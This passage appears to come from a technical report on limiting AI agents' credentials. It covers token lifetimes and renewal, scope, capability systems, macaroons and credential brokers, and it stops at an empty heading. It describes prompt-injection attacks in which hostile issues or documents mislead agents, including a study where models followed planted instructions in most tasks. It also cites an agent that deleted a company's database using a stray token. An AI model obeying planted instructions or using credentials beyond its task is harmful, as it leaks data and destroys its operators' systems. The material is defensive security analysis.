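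The workload asks a local interface for its identity. It needs no password for this, because software on the machine works out which process is asking. It then receives its name, a private key and a short-lived certificate that links the two. Other programs can verify the certificate against the organisation's root keys. The key and certificate change frequently and automatically, so nobody has to install a secret along with the program. If someone steals a key, they can impersonate the workload, but CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* notes that they can't reuse the key after it expires. (CNCF is the foundation that hosts the project.)

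SPIFFE relies on other software to isolate workloads well enough that a malicious one can't steal another's credentials. An agent system should therefore run its broker and any code the model writes as separate workloads. If they share a container, as the harness and the model's code did in Anthropic's first hosting design, the code may be able to use the broker's identity.

A workload's identity also doesn't depend on what the program has read, so a triage agent that has just followed instructions in a hostile issue can still authenticate as the triage agent.

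### Theft and a running agent

Two different limits apply to the misuse of a token. Let r be the number of calls per second, L the token's lifetime in seconds, a its age when someone steals it, and S the number of seconds left in the agent's session. A thief who has only the token can make at most

N = r(L − a)

calls. A compromised agent that is still running and can renew its token freely can make

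N = rS

calls. The lifetime L doesn't appear in the second formula, because each time a token expires the agent gets another.

At five calls a second, a thief who copies a 60-second token the moment it is issued can make 300 calls. During a one-hour session, a compromised agent can use 60 such tokens to make 18,000 calls. If it leaks its last token just before the session ends, a thief can add up to 300 more.

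| Credential | Calls by a thief with a new copy | Calls by a compromised agent in a one-hour session |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day key | 38,880,000 | 18,000 |
| One-hour token | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| 60-second token, free renewal | 300 | 18,000 |
| 60-second token tied to a key that the agent can use, free renewal | 0 | 18,000 |
| 60-second token, at most five renewals | 300 | 1,800 |

Replacing a 90-day key with a 60-second token cuts the number of calls a thief can make by a factor of 129,600. It doesn't restrict a compromised agent unless someone also limits renewals. The rate of five calls a second is only an illustration, and a thief with several computers might make far more. A token's lifetime limits only how long misuse can last, so the service also needs a limit on the number of calls.

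The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an old token it found in the company's code. A 60-second token would have expired long before the agent found it. But if the agent had been able to request a new token with the same rights, a 60-second lifetime wouldn't have prevented the deletion, which took about nine seconds.

Unrestricted renewal is common. AWS's *Methods to assume a role* explains that AWS computing services supply programs with temporary credentials and update them automatically, so a program always has a valid set. This suits a web server that runs for months, but for an agent it means the length of the session is the limit that matters.

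Revoking credentials doesn't necessarily end an agent's access either. When an administrator revokes a role's sessions, AWS denies all access to anyone who assumed the role beforehand or within about 30 seconds afterwards. Anyone who assumes it later is unaffected, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. A compromised agent can assume the role again if it is still running and the role still trusts it, so the administrator also has to stop the agent or remove it from the role's trust policy. Revocation also interrupts every other user of the role, which is a reason to give each agent its own.

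The time it takes to notice a problem also matters. If an administrator needs ten minutes to notice, the agent can make 3,000 calls first. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of comments sent to the US standards agency NIST, reports that companies called for "machine-speed revocation" alongside scoped authorization.

### Controls on a running agent

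Since a shorter lifetime barely restrains a running agent, an organisation has to restrain it through renewal rules, rate limits and scope.

A renewal rule works only if it depends on something that a compromised agent can't supply. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) makes tokens non-renewable, so an agent must prove its identity again and pass another policy check for each new token. A compromised agent can still prove its identity, so the protection has to come from the policy check. For the triage agent, the issuer could tie each token to one open issue and refuse to grant another once that issue has a label. It could also allow five renewals and then require a maintainer to look at the session. The five-renewal limit is how the agent in the table ends up with 1,800 calls.

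Rate limits can be much stricter than the technical maximum. If the repository gets 20 new issues on a busy day, the agent has no reason to label more than a few dozen issues an hour. A limit of 50 an hour would reduce the 18,000 possible calls to 50, whatever the token's lifetime. The broker or the hosting service has to count calls across all of an agent's tokens, because a limit on each token would reset at every renewal.

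Scope determines how much harm each call can do. A maintainer can fix fifty wrong labels in a few minutes, but a single call that deletes a repository may be impossible to undo, so a rate limit that allows even one such call does not make it safe. An organisation should therefore restrict scope first.

A short lifetime is still useful during a session because changes to the agent's permissions take effect sooner. If the organisation withdraws the right to add labels, an agent with 60-second tokens loses it within a minute, while one with a one-hour token may keep it for almost an hour.

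### Where scope falls short

An issuer can't make a scope narrower than the permissions a service offers. Crane's token for managing web domains could also delete PocketOS's storage because Railway didn't separate the two rights. Posta describes the vast majority of agents' credentials as long-lived and coarse. Suppose the hosting service's narrowest permission for labels also covers closing issues and editing their text. The organisation can still restrict the agent to labels by having the broker keep the token and forward only label changes, but only the broker's gate enforces that restriction, so anyone with a copy of the token could take all three actions.

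Tasks also change while the agent is working, so scopes pose the same dilemma as the policies that Kaer was built to improve on. A triage agent might start on a simple installation question and find that it has to read private code to answer it. Either its token covers private code during hundreds of tasks that don't need it, or the agent has to ask for more scope after it has read a stranger's text.

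NIST has not yet settled how to handle this. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper from February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict the actions it will need, and whether authorization policies could change as an agent gains new tools. They proposed building on existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE. The project focuses on agents inside companies and, for now, excludes external agents from untrusted sources.

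The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement for Galluzzo's conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). By November, NIST had summarised the comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and was inviting more on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.) Commenters whose filings the Technology Policy Institute summarised broadly agreed that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

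Narrow scopes don't prevent harmful combinations either, such as reading private code and then posting it in a public reply. If the triage agent has a separate token for each step, the hosting service will find both tokens valid and both calls within their scope. The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten permissions make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, even ignoring the order in which an agent might use them. Booth and colleagues similarly ask how to determine whether a user may see an agent's answer when it combines information from several sources and is more sensitive than any of its parts.

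The issuer can block a known bad combination of tokens by keeping a record of each session. For example, once the triage agent has received a token for private code, the issuer could stop giving it tokens for public replies. Before releasing the code token, the issuer would also have to wait for earlier reply tokens to expire, which could take up to 60 seconds or up to an hour, depending on their lifetime. The drawback is that an agent that has read the private code can no longer answer the person who reported the bug.

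Giving the two rights to different agents avoids that drawback only if the agent that reads the code can't pass it to the agent that posts replies. Hartman rates combining several agents' scopes as a high-severity threat.

### Anthropic's objection to relying on scope

In April 2026, Anthropic's engineers objected that narrow scope assumes limits on what a model can work out. The same objection applies to anyone who approves a token. A maintainer might approve a labelling token because labels seem harmless, forgetting that a script publishes a release whenever an issue is labelled "ready". An older model might never discover that the token can trigger a release, but a newer one could work it out from the repository's files.

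Scope doesn't depend only on the model's limitations. If the hosting service checks tokens correctly, it will refuse a request to delete a repository with a labelling token, however capable the model is. The model's ability does affect what it can bring about indirectly, through scripts, other programs and people that react to labels. Scope therefore puts a firm limit on an agent's permission and a looser one on its authority. The looser limit is still useful, because an organisation can find everything that reacts to a label much more easily than everything an administrator could do.

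Keeping tokens out of the agent's reach, as Anthropic does, protects against theft more thoroughly than a short lifetime, but a token's scope still limits what the agent can do through the component that uses it. In Anthropic's design, the system uses a separate access token for each code repository and sets up the connection before the agent starts work, so the agent can download code and upload changes without handling the token. If an outsider misleads the agent, it can still upload a harmful change to that repository, but the token's scope prevents it from doing the same to the others.

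## Capability-based security

A broker usually holds rights for several purposes and has to work out which one applies to each request. If the planner names a repository and the broker tries its token there, the request succeeds whenever the token covers that repository, even if nobody meant the planner to reach it. Narrow scopes limit the damage, but the broker still chooses a right based on a name the planner supplied. Capability-based security instead requires every request to carry the right it depends on.

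A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) traces the term to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn and gives the classical definition as an object's name paired with a set of access rights. Anyone can write down a pair such as "public repository, add labels", so the system also has to ensure that a program holds a capability only if it received or created it legitimately.

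The word "capability" has other uses. On Linux, capabilities are flags that don't refer to a particular resource. One of them, for example, lets a program change the owner of any file on the system. Some papers on agents, including the one that introduced CaMeL, use the word for labels that record where data came from and who may receive it. In most writing about AI, a capability is something a model can do.

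### Lists and ambient authority

Suppose the organisation with the triage agent writes down everyone's rights in a table, which computer scientists call an access matrix.

| | Public repository | Private repository | Billing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | read, label, reply | read, write | none |
| Triage agent | read, label, reply | read | none |
| Accountant | none | none | read, write |

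An access-control list is one column of this table, and the system stores it with the resource. A capability system stores the rows instead, so each program holds references to the resources it may use.

With an access-control list, a program asks for a resource by name and the system checks the program's identity. The program never indicates which of its rights it means to use. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, defined as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world where doors have no keys and open by themselves for the right people. Unix files work this way, and so does an agent that runs under an employee's login, since it can open anything the employee can just by naming it.

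### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities is a short article from 1988, Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*. It describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. (Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed inessential details.)

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file there called STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a licence to write files in its home directory, SYSX. That directory also contained BILL, the file with the billing information.

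Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user had learned the name of the billing file, BILL, and supplied it. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

The code for writing debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and Hardy finds no good way to repair it. The compiler can't reject every file in another directory, because users have good reasons to send output there. It could reject files in SYSX, but that directory name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to files there. It could reject BILL, but then someone would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The system's rules for opening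 a file had grown so complicated that Hardy needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s to write them down.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority. It used the user's authority to write the debugging output and its own licence to write the statistics, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one to apply. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, so that the operating system would refuse if the compiler tried to open BILL on the user's authority. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some rights had nothing to do with files.

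In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for STAT from the start. A user who wanted debugging output would supply a capability for the output file instead of its name. The compiler would write its statistics through its own capability and the debugging output through the user's. A user with no right to BILL would have no capability for it, and knowing its name wouldn't provide access. The error disappears because the system no longer combines a name from one party with a right from another.

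Miller and colleagues simplify Hardy's story by giving the compiler a right to the file BILL itself. In Hardy's version, the compiler had that right only because of where the file happened to be, much as Crane's token for managing web domains happened to cover PocketOS's storage too.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the same error for agents. Let R be the set of allowed pairs of a user or program and a resource. An agent that accesses a target on a user's behalf is a confused deputy when

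(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R.

For example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up with its own administrative rights. A gate can test for this if it knows who is asking. Who is asking is less clear with the triage agent, because the maintainers set the task but a stranger's bug report may have shaped the request.

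### Capabilities in working software

A Unix file descriptor is close to a capability. When a program opens a file, the operating system gives it a descriptor, a small number that refers to an entry in a table the program can't edit. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also called *The Confused Deputy*, use descriptors to fix Hardy's compiler. A launcher opens the debug file and passes the descriptor to the compiler, which can't gain access to other files by guessing numbers.

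Capsicum, part of the FreeBSD operating system since version 9.0, builds on this. A program that enters Capsicum's capability mode loses the ordinary rights of the user who runs it and can't look up files by name in the computer's general file system. It keeps the descriptors it already has, and other programs can send it more. A harness could open the project's folder, pass the descriptor to the process that runs the model's code, and put that process in capability mode. The code then couldn't open a token in the developer's home directory, even if the model knew where it was. It could still read a token inside the project's folder, so Capsicum wouldn't have hidden the one that PocketOS kept in its code.

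A planner can't hold a descriptor, because all it does is emit text. The broker can instead keep a table of capabilities for each session and give the planner only their numbers. In the session for issue 412, number 1 might stand for labelling that issue and number 2 for replying to it. When the planner asks to use number 2, the broker looks up the entry and makes the call, but it has no entry to look up if the planner asks for the payroll repository by name. The planner could print the numbers in a public reply without harm, since they mean nothing outside the session.

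*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement called CapScope. CapScope derives an upper limit for the whole task from trusted input, keeps each agent's capabilities outside the model's context, and checks every tool call against the calling agent's capabilities.

### How capabilities spread

A program may start with a capability, as the compiler would have had one for STAT, or it may create a resource and get the first capability for it. Otherwise, another program must give it the capability, and that program must already hold capabilities for both the resource and reaching the recipient. In an example from Miller and colleagues, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if she has access to both of them.

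An introduction therefore can't connect two programs that had no chain of capabilities between them. To keep an agent from getting a right to the payroll repository, the organisation can check that no chain connects the agent with anything that holds such a right, whichever way the capabilities point. The direction doesn't matter because a holder that can reach the agent could hand it the right.

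A holder can also pass on less authority than it has, which security engineers call attenuation. For example, the broker could create an intermediary that forwards requests to add labels and drops everything else, then give the agent a capability for the intermediary instead of the repository.

An intermediary also lets Alice withdraw access. She creates a forwarder to Carol, gives Bob a capability for it, and keeps the control that switches it off. Bob's messages reach Carol through the forwarder until Alice uses the control. After that, Bob still has his capability but can't use it to reach Carol. If he has passed it to Ted, Ted loses access too, because his capability is for the same forwarder. Redell described this method in 1974.

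Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, apply attenuation and revocation to agents that hand subtasks to other agents. Each capability refers to a grant,

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩,

where h is the holder, p the purpose, L the kinds of data it may move, O the operations it may perform, S the destinations it may send data to, d the number of further levels of delegation, and r a record of whether someone has revoked it. An agent with grant G can create a child grant G′ only if

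p′ lies within p, L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S and d′ < d.

In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent delegates the formatting to a second agent, which is allowed to transform the text and send it to the user. The contract contains a malicious instruction to send the restrictive covenants to an outside address. The monitor blocks the transfer because that address isn't in S, the list of permitted recipients, and the second agent can't bypass the block by creating a helper with a longer list. If the user cancels the task, the monitor revokes the original grant and every grant derived from it, so an agent that resumes after the cancellation can't use its old rights.

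In DelegateGuard, a trusted component derives the first grant from the user's task. If that grant is too broad, the monitor will enforce it as it is. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also suggests limiting which permissions an agent may pass on, since an agent can be good at its own job but a poor judge of whom to trust.

### Three objections

Miller and colleagues dispute three common beliefs about capabilities. One is that capabilities are equivalent to access-control lists, because the rows and columns of a table contain the same information. This is true of the table at a single moment, but the two kinds of system differ in how programs refer to resources and in how the table changes. Lists require a separate set of names for resources, so a user can pass a program the name of a resource without passing the right to use it, as happened at Tymshare. Lists also need stable names for whoever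 holds the rights, and in practice administrators write the lists for user accounts. A capability system can give each running copy of a program its own rights, so the organisation could give the session for issue 412 different rights from the one for issue 413 without opening an account for either.

Some also believe that a capability system can't stop rights from spreading, because any holder can pass them on. Boebert made an influential argument for this in 1984. Suppose Bob has a high security clearance and Alice a low one. Bob may read from low-level memory but not write to it, so that he can't leak secrets there. Alice has a capability to write to that memory, and she stores the capability there. Bob reads it and can now copy secrets into low-level memory.

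Boebert's argument assumes that programs can send a capability anywhere they can send data. Miller and colleagues reply that nearly all capability systems distinguish capabilities from data, so the right to read data from memory doesn't include the right to fetch capabilities from it. This reply works for entries in a broker's table but not for bearer tokens, which are ordinary text that an agent can write into any message it sends. An organisation that gives its planner tokens and calls them capabilities still faces Boebert's problem.

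The last belief is that nobody can take back a capability. This is literally true, but Alice's forwarder can still end the access. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro attribute supposed proofs of such beliefs to analyses that consider only who holds which rights, and leave out what programs such as the forwarder do with the messages they receive.

All of these writers advocate capability systems. Shapiro helped build one, the operating system EROS, and Hardy worked for the company behind another, KeyKOS. Hardy reports that capability systems usually turned out smaller than equivalent systems based on lists, but gives no figures. The logical replies don't depend on such claims, and working systems exist, including seL4, whose developers have mathematically verified its kernel. Hardy admits a more serious practical problem, which is that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms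 sometimes had the disadvantages of both. Most agents are in this position, because a broker can use capabilities with the planner but the hosting service will still expect an ordinary token.

### Can an agent widen its own access?

If programs can pass rights to one another, an organisation needs to know where those rights might end up. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) made this a mathematical question in *Protection in Operating Systems*. Their model consists of an access matrix, a set of rights and a list of commands. A command checks whether certain rights are in the matrix and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys programs and resources. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another program the right to read the file.

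A command leaks a right r if it enters r in a cell that didn't contain it before. A starting matrix Q₀ is unsafe for r if

Q₀ ⊢* Q and some command leaks r from Q,

where ⊢* stands for any number of commands, including none. The safety question is whether a given Q₀ is unsafe.

Leaks in this sense aren't always bad, since owners often share files. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend removing trusted parties from the matrix before checking for leaks. The organisation would remove its maintainers, who can grant write access whenever they like, and check whether the triage agent and the remaining programs could still grant new write access.

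No algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. Harrison and colleagues proved this by showing that a protection system can imitate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A program represents each cell of the tape and owns the program for the next cell. The rights that a program holds over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is currently at that cell, the machine's state. Commands change these rights to match each step of the machine, and add a program whenever the machine needs a new cell. The system leaks the right that stands for the machine's final state exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will.

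The theorem rules out a universal test, but an organisation can still prove that its own system is safe. The question becomes decidable if commands can't create anything, although the answer may take impractically long to compute. It is also decidable if each command performs only one operation, but Harrison and colleagues thought such systems unrealistic. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the 1976 analysis of how hard that case is.)

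Designers can get a fast answer by allowing only a few well-chosen commands. The take-grant model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder introduced in 1976, represents a system as a graph whose arrows show who has which rights over what. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, gives four rules for changing the graph:

- **Take:** if X has the take right over Y, X can copy any right that Y has.
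- **Grant:** if X has the grant right over Y, X can give Y any right that X has.
- **Create:** X can create a new Y and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** X can give up rights over Y.

Suppose the graph contains an agent A, a broker B and a private repository R, and only B can read and write R. If A has the take right over B, A can take B's right to write to R in one step. Model-written code was in much the same position as A in Anthropic's first hosting design.

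Now suppose A has only the grant right over B, perhaps so that it can hand the broker a capability for a file to upload. Rights appear to flow only from the agent to the broker, but A can still get the right to write to R:

1. A creates an object V and has the take and grant rights over it.
2. A grants B the grant right over V.
3. B grants V the right to write to R.
4. A takes the right to write to R from V.

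A broker that follows its specification wouldn't carry out step 3. The take-grant test assumes that every active party cooperates, so it shows what could happen if the broker had a bug or the agent persuaded it to help.

In a safer arrangement, neither A nor B has take or grant rights over anything, and they communicate through a mailbox that both can read and write. A can then never get a right to R, however many objects it creates, by the theorem Bishop presents. A right can reach A only if some party already has it and a suitable path of take and grant rights connects that party to A. An algorithm can check for such a path in time proportional to the size of the starting graph, because it doesn't have to try sequences of commands.

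Even so, the agent may learn everything in the repository, including the private code, without ever getting a right to it. Under Bishop's separate rules for information flow, the broker can read the repository, write what it finds in the mailbox and let the agent read it there. The broker can also write to the repository at the agent's request. The take-grant test determines which permissions the agent can acquire, but the agent's authority also depends on what the broker will do for it.

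### Macaroons

An operating system's table of capabilities works on one machine, but agents mostly use services on other people's machines. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes bearer tokens for such services, called macaroons. Anyone holding a macaroon can add restrictions to it but can't remove them. The broker can therefore narrow a macaroon without calling an authorization server, which token exchange requires.

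Macaroons use HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, and the code doesn't reveal the key. Let K be a secret key known only to the issuing service, id an identifier from which the service can find K, and c₁, …, cₙ the restrictions, or caveats. The codes form a chain:

σ₀ = HMAC(K, id)

σᵢ = HMAC(σᵢ₋₁, cᵢ) for i = 1, …, n

The macaroon contains id, the caveats and the last code, σₙ, but none of the earlier codes.

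Suppose the hosting service gives the broker a macaroon for all the organisation's repositories, with no caveats. The broker narrows it for the triage agent:

σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, "repository = public")

σ₂ = HMAC(σ₁, "operation = add label")

σ₃ = HMAC(σ₂, "time < 14:05")

The agent receives id, the three caveats and σ₃. It can narrow the macaroon further by using σ₃ as the key for a fourth caveat, such as "issue = 412". To remove the time limit, it would need σ₂, which it can't work out from σ₃. If it deletes the time limit from the text and leaves σ₃ in place, the service recomputes the chain from K, gets σ₂ instead of σ₃ and refuses the request. Adding "time < 18:00" doesn't help, because every caveat has to hold. The broker must keep σ₀, σ₁ and σ₂ from the agent, since anyone who has an earlier code can leave out the later caveats.

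A caveat can also require proof from another service. For example, the broker could require the organisation's login service to confirm that a maintainer is signed in. The broker creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies in the caveat, one for the login service and one for the hosting service. The login service checks that the maintainer is signed in and uses the new key to issue a second macaroon, which the agent sends with the first. The second macaroon can expire within seconds, so the agent loses access soon after the maintainer signs out. The hosting service needs no arrangement with the login service.

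*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) gives formal security proofs for several versions of the design. The design's main practical drawback is that only the issuing service can check a macaroon of this kind, because checking requires K. If a hosting service doesn't support macaroons, an organisation's broker could issue its own, check them when the agent makes a request, and then call the hosting service with an ordinary token.

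Macaroons are also still strings of characters. If an agent posts one in public, anyone who meets the caveats can use it.

### Using a rightful capability badly

Capabilities control which rights an agent receives, but not how well it uses them. Hardy's solution works because the compiler's code always uses the user's capability for debugging output and its own for statistics. Miller and colleagues warn that any program with several capabilities has to keep track of what each is for, and that one that tries every capability for every operation can still be a confused deputy. A compiler's programmers can write the purpose of each capability into its code, but a planner has to choose which one to use each time, based on a prompt that may include a stranger's text.

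A misled planner with capabilities for reading the private code and posting public replies can therefore still publish the code, as it could with two narrowly scoped tokens. The planner explicitly selects two rights it already holds, so it needs neither a forged capability nor ambient authority. *Conflux* (2026), a design for preventing privilege escalation in agents, excludes such cases from its guarantee because an adversary may be using authority it already holds.

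To test the limits of capabilities, Tran-Truong and colleagues planted hostile instructions in 45 simulated tasks based on five kinds of office work, such as sorting email and reviewing code. One openly available model proposed an action that served the attacker in 42 of the tasks, and another did so in 44. DelegateGuard blocked all of these actions. In a separate study of 90 runs with longer conversations, it reduced the leakage rate from 84.4% to 20%, and the agents still completed their tasks.

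They also proved that a monitor that checks neither the content nor the quantity of data can't prevent leaks to an authorised destination that outsiders can see. The reply box on a public issue is such a destination, so the triage agent's broker would also have to check each reply's content.

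## Brokered execution

A token or capability determines what a component may do, but something still has to call the hosting service. In brokered execution, the agent asks a broker for an action, and the broker either performs it with its own credentials or gives the agent a weaker credential to perform it. Brokered execution takes three forms, which differ in what the agent holds and when the action happens.

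A proxy adds the credential to the agent's own request. To label issue 412, the triage agent's harness sends the usual labelling request without a token. The proxy checks the request, attaches the token, forwards the request to the service and returns the response to the agent. The response shows immediately whether the label is in place, and the agent never receives the token.

A token-issuing broker gives the agent a limited, short-lived credential instead of calling the service itself. To label issue 412, for example, the harness requests a token from the broker, receives one that permits little else and expires within a minute, and uses it to call the hosting service directly.

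With staged writes, the agent changes nothing while it runs. It records each intended change, such as adding the label "bug" to issue 412. After the agent finishes, a separate job reads the record, checks each entry and makes the calls with its own token. The agent therefore can't react to the results.

A system can mix these forms. GitHub's agents, for instance, read through proxies and write through staging.

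### The Credential Broker for Agents

Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A), in which Hartman makes tokens non-renewable, describes each step a token-issuing broker takes. Suppose an agent has to post a weekly summary in a company's Slack channel.

1. The agent fills in a request envelope, a signed form that names the agent, the service, the action, the channel, the scope and a lifetime of 60 seconds.
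2. It sends the envelope to the policy decision point, the component that decides. Both sides prove their identity with certificates. The agent's certificate comes from SPIFFE and lasts for one session, by default an hour.
3. The policy decision point compares the request with the organisation's policy and the agent's usual behaviour. It approves the request, refuses it or refers it to a person, and it may narrow the scope.
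4. If it approves, it signs a decision that fixes the scope and lifetime, and sends this to the credential delivery point.
5. The credential delivery point checks the signature and fetches the long-lived credential from a vault. It uses that credential to obtain a short-lived token, then erases the credential from memory.
6. The agent receives the token and calls Slack.
7. The token expires, and the agent has to start again at step 1 to get another.

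The envelope also has a field for the agent's reasons, which the policy decision point must ignore.

Each step leaves an entry in a log that neither component can alter or delete. An entry records the agent, the decision, the scope, who approved the request and a hash of the envelope, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the envelope. The broker issues no tokens if the log is unavailable or if the policy component, the delivery component or the vault fails. In an emergency, two people acting together can bypass the policy decision point for a limited period, 30 minutes by default, and the log still records what happens. The agent calls Slack directly, so the broker can record that it issued a token but not what the agent posted.

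In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman describes an agent that reads performance data from AWS, queries a database, opens tickets in Jira and alerts staff on Slack. Without a broker, the agent holds four long-lived credentials at once. With CB4A, an attacker who compromises it while it is reading the performance data gets one read-only token that expires in less than a minute. Hartman concludes that the attacker can't move on to the other services, because those credentials don't exist yet. This is true if the attacker only steals the token, but a misled agent that keeps running can request the other three credentials, and the policy will probably allow it because the agent's job requires all four.

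### Why one component decides and another delivers

Hartman's rule is that the policy decision point must never touch a credential and the credential delivery point must never make a policy decision. This keeps secrets away from the component most exposed to malformed or hostile input, the policy decision point, which has to interpret envelopes that an agent composed. An intruder who exploits a flaw in it finds no secrets in its memory. The credential delivery point handles the secrets but accepts only signed decisions, so an agent has little opportunity to send it unexpected input.

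OpenSSH also keeps the code that reads untrusted messages away from the private key, but its monitor both checks requests and signs with the key. CB4A separates these two jobs. The separation is more useful in CB4A because its policy software is likely to be larger and to change more often than OpenSSH's short table of requests.

Hartman writes of the policy decision point and the credential delivery point that "compromise of one does not yield the other," but the protection is uneven. An attacker who controlled the policy decision point and any one agent could approve that agent's requests and collect short-lived tokens. An attacker who controlled the credential delivery point could read long-lived credentials as they passed through and use them without approval. Hartman rates a compromise of the delivery component as critical and calls its brief exposure to the real credential irreducible.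 The split therefore protects secrets from faults in the policy software, but the delivery software still has to be small and well defended.

Brokered execution also depends on keeping the components separate in practice. For a home user, Hartman describes three programs on one computer: one for identity, one for policy, and a proxy that handles both credential delivery and vault access. Hartman calls the trust model identical to a large company's. The rule about who decides is the same, but enforcing it on a single machine depends on one operating system, which the agent may also be running on.

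### Models A, B and C

The Slack example follows what Hartman calls Model B. CB4A also has two alternatives, which differ in what the agent receives.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent gets | No service credential | A token that lasts seconds or minutes | The real long-lived key |
| Who calls the service | The broker | The agent | The agent |
| How long a stolen credential works | Nothing to steal | Until it expires | Until someone revokes it |
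| Which services it works with | Any | Those that can issue short-lived tokens | Any |
| Hartman's advice | Fallback | First choice | Old services with no alternative |

In Model C, the broker hands the agent the actual key and schedules it to be revoked when the task ends or after a set period. If the revocation fails, the key keeps working. This contradicts CB4A's main claim that "Agents never hold real long-lived credentials." Hartman discourages Model C and has its use flagged in the log, but an organisation that wants the claim to be true has to leave Model C out. Model C is simpler and faster than Model A, but Model A works with the same old services and keeps the key in the broker, so the organisation should rarely lose access to a service.

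Posta, whose company sells a gateway built on Model A, thinks Hartman ranks the other two in the wrong order and would make Model A the first choice for most companies. He points out that few services check tokens tied to a key, and that Model B leaves a usable secret in the agent's memory. Model A also has an advantage unrelated to theft, because every request passes through a proxy that can refuse it even if the token would allow it. Under Model B, the broker has no further control once it hands over the token.

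According to Posta, a company can't exchange an employee's login for that person's token at GitHub, Slack, Salesforce or Jira. His company's gateway, which proxies the agent's calls, therefore holds back the first call and returns a link where the employee can approve access in a browser. The gateway stores the resulting tokens by employee and service and attaches them to later calls. A newer protocol, ID-JAG, lets the company's login system authorise access without the approval screen if the outside service supports it, but the gateway still has to store a token. Posta acknowledges that the token store becomes a high-value target.

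Hartman, however, lists GitHub among the services that can issue short-lived tokens on demand. Hartman means the tokens of an app installed on particular repositories, while Posta means tokens that let software act as a particular person. The triage agent could use the app's tokens, because its job doesn't require it to post under a maintainer's name.

CB4A is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF, and has no official standing. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and there is no sign of a second version or a successor. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes a protocol in the same area but is a separate draft by a different author.

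### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Customers use Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting agents, in production. Its first design put credentials and model-written code in the same container. Anthropic later split the system into a harness, a session log and a sandbox where the code runs. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending it a name and an input and getting text back. Two patterns keep access tokens out of the sandbox.

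One pattern ties access to a specific resource. For example, the agent gets a working connection to one code repository, much like a capability, and never handles the token that the connection uses.

Model-written code could read a token stored in the sandbox's own settings, so the token's location matters. Anthropic's original account doesn't cover this, but its *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) lists tokens for GitHub repositories among those kept in a separate vault, from which a proxy fetches them when needed. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one such connection in Claude Code on the web, a related product. The sandbox there holds a special credential for use with a proxy. The proxy checks the credential and the content of the upload, including whether it goes to the permitted branch, before it attaches the real token and contacts GitHub.

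The other pattern puts the vault behind a proxy and is used for tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside services. When the model calls one of these tools, the proxy receives a token tied to the session, looks up that session's credentials, and makes the call. The vault encrypts each secret with one key and that key with another (envelope encryption), and it releases a secret only in response to a signed request.

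Some programs won't start unless they find a key in an environment variable. In its hosted sandboxes, OpenAI fills the variable with a placeholder, and a network proxy replaces it with the real secret when a request goes to an approved host. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* suggests the same method to customers who run their own sandboxes. An agent that publishes the placeholder doesn't expose the secret. But any code in the sandbox can still send a request to an approved host, and the proxy will add the secret.

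In Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the head of Kernel, a customer that runs browsers for agents, describes an agent that connects to the databases where Kernel tracks usage and customer conversations. The vault keeps the database password from the agent, but it doesn't change the database account's permissions, which determine what the agent could be misled into reading.

The design mainly supports premise 1 of the five behind separation, that the agent can't reach a secret. It also supports premise 2 for any service that the agent can use only through the proxy. Premises 3 and 4, on how the gate decides and what it allows, depend largely on the customer, who chooses the tools, the scope of the stored tokens and any permission policies.

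### GitHub's Agentic Workflows

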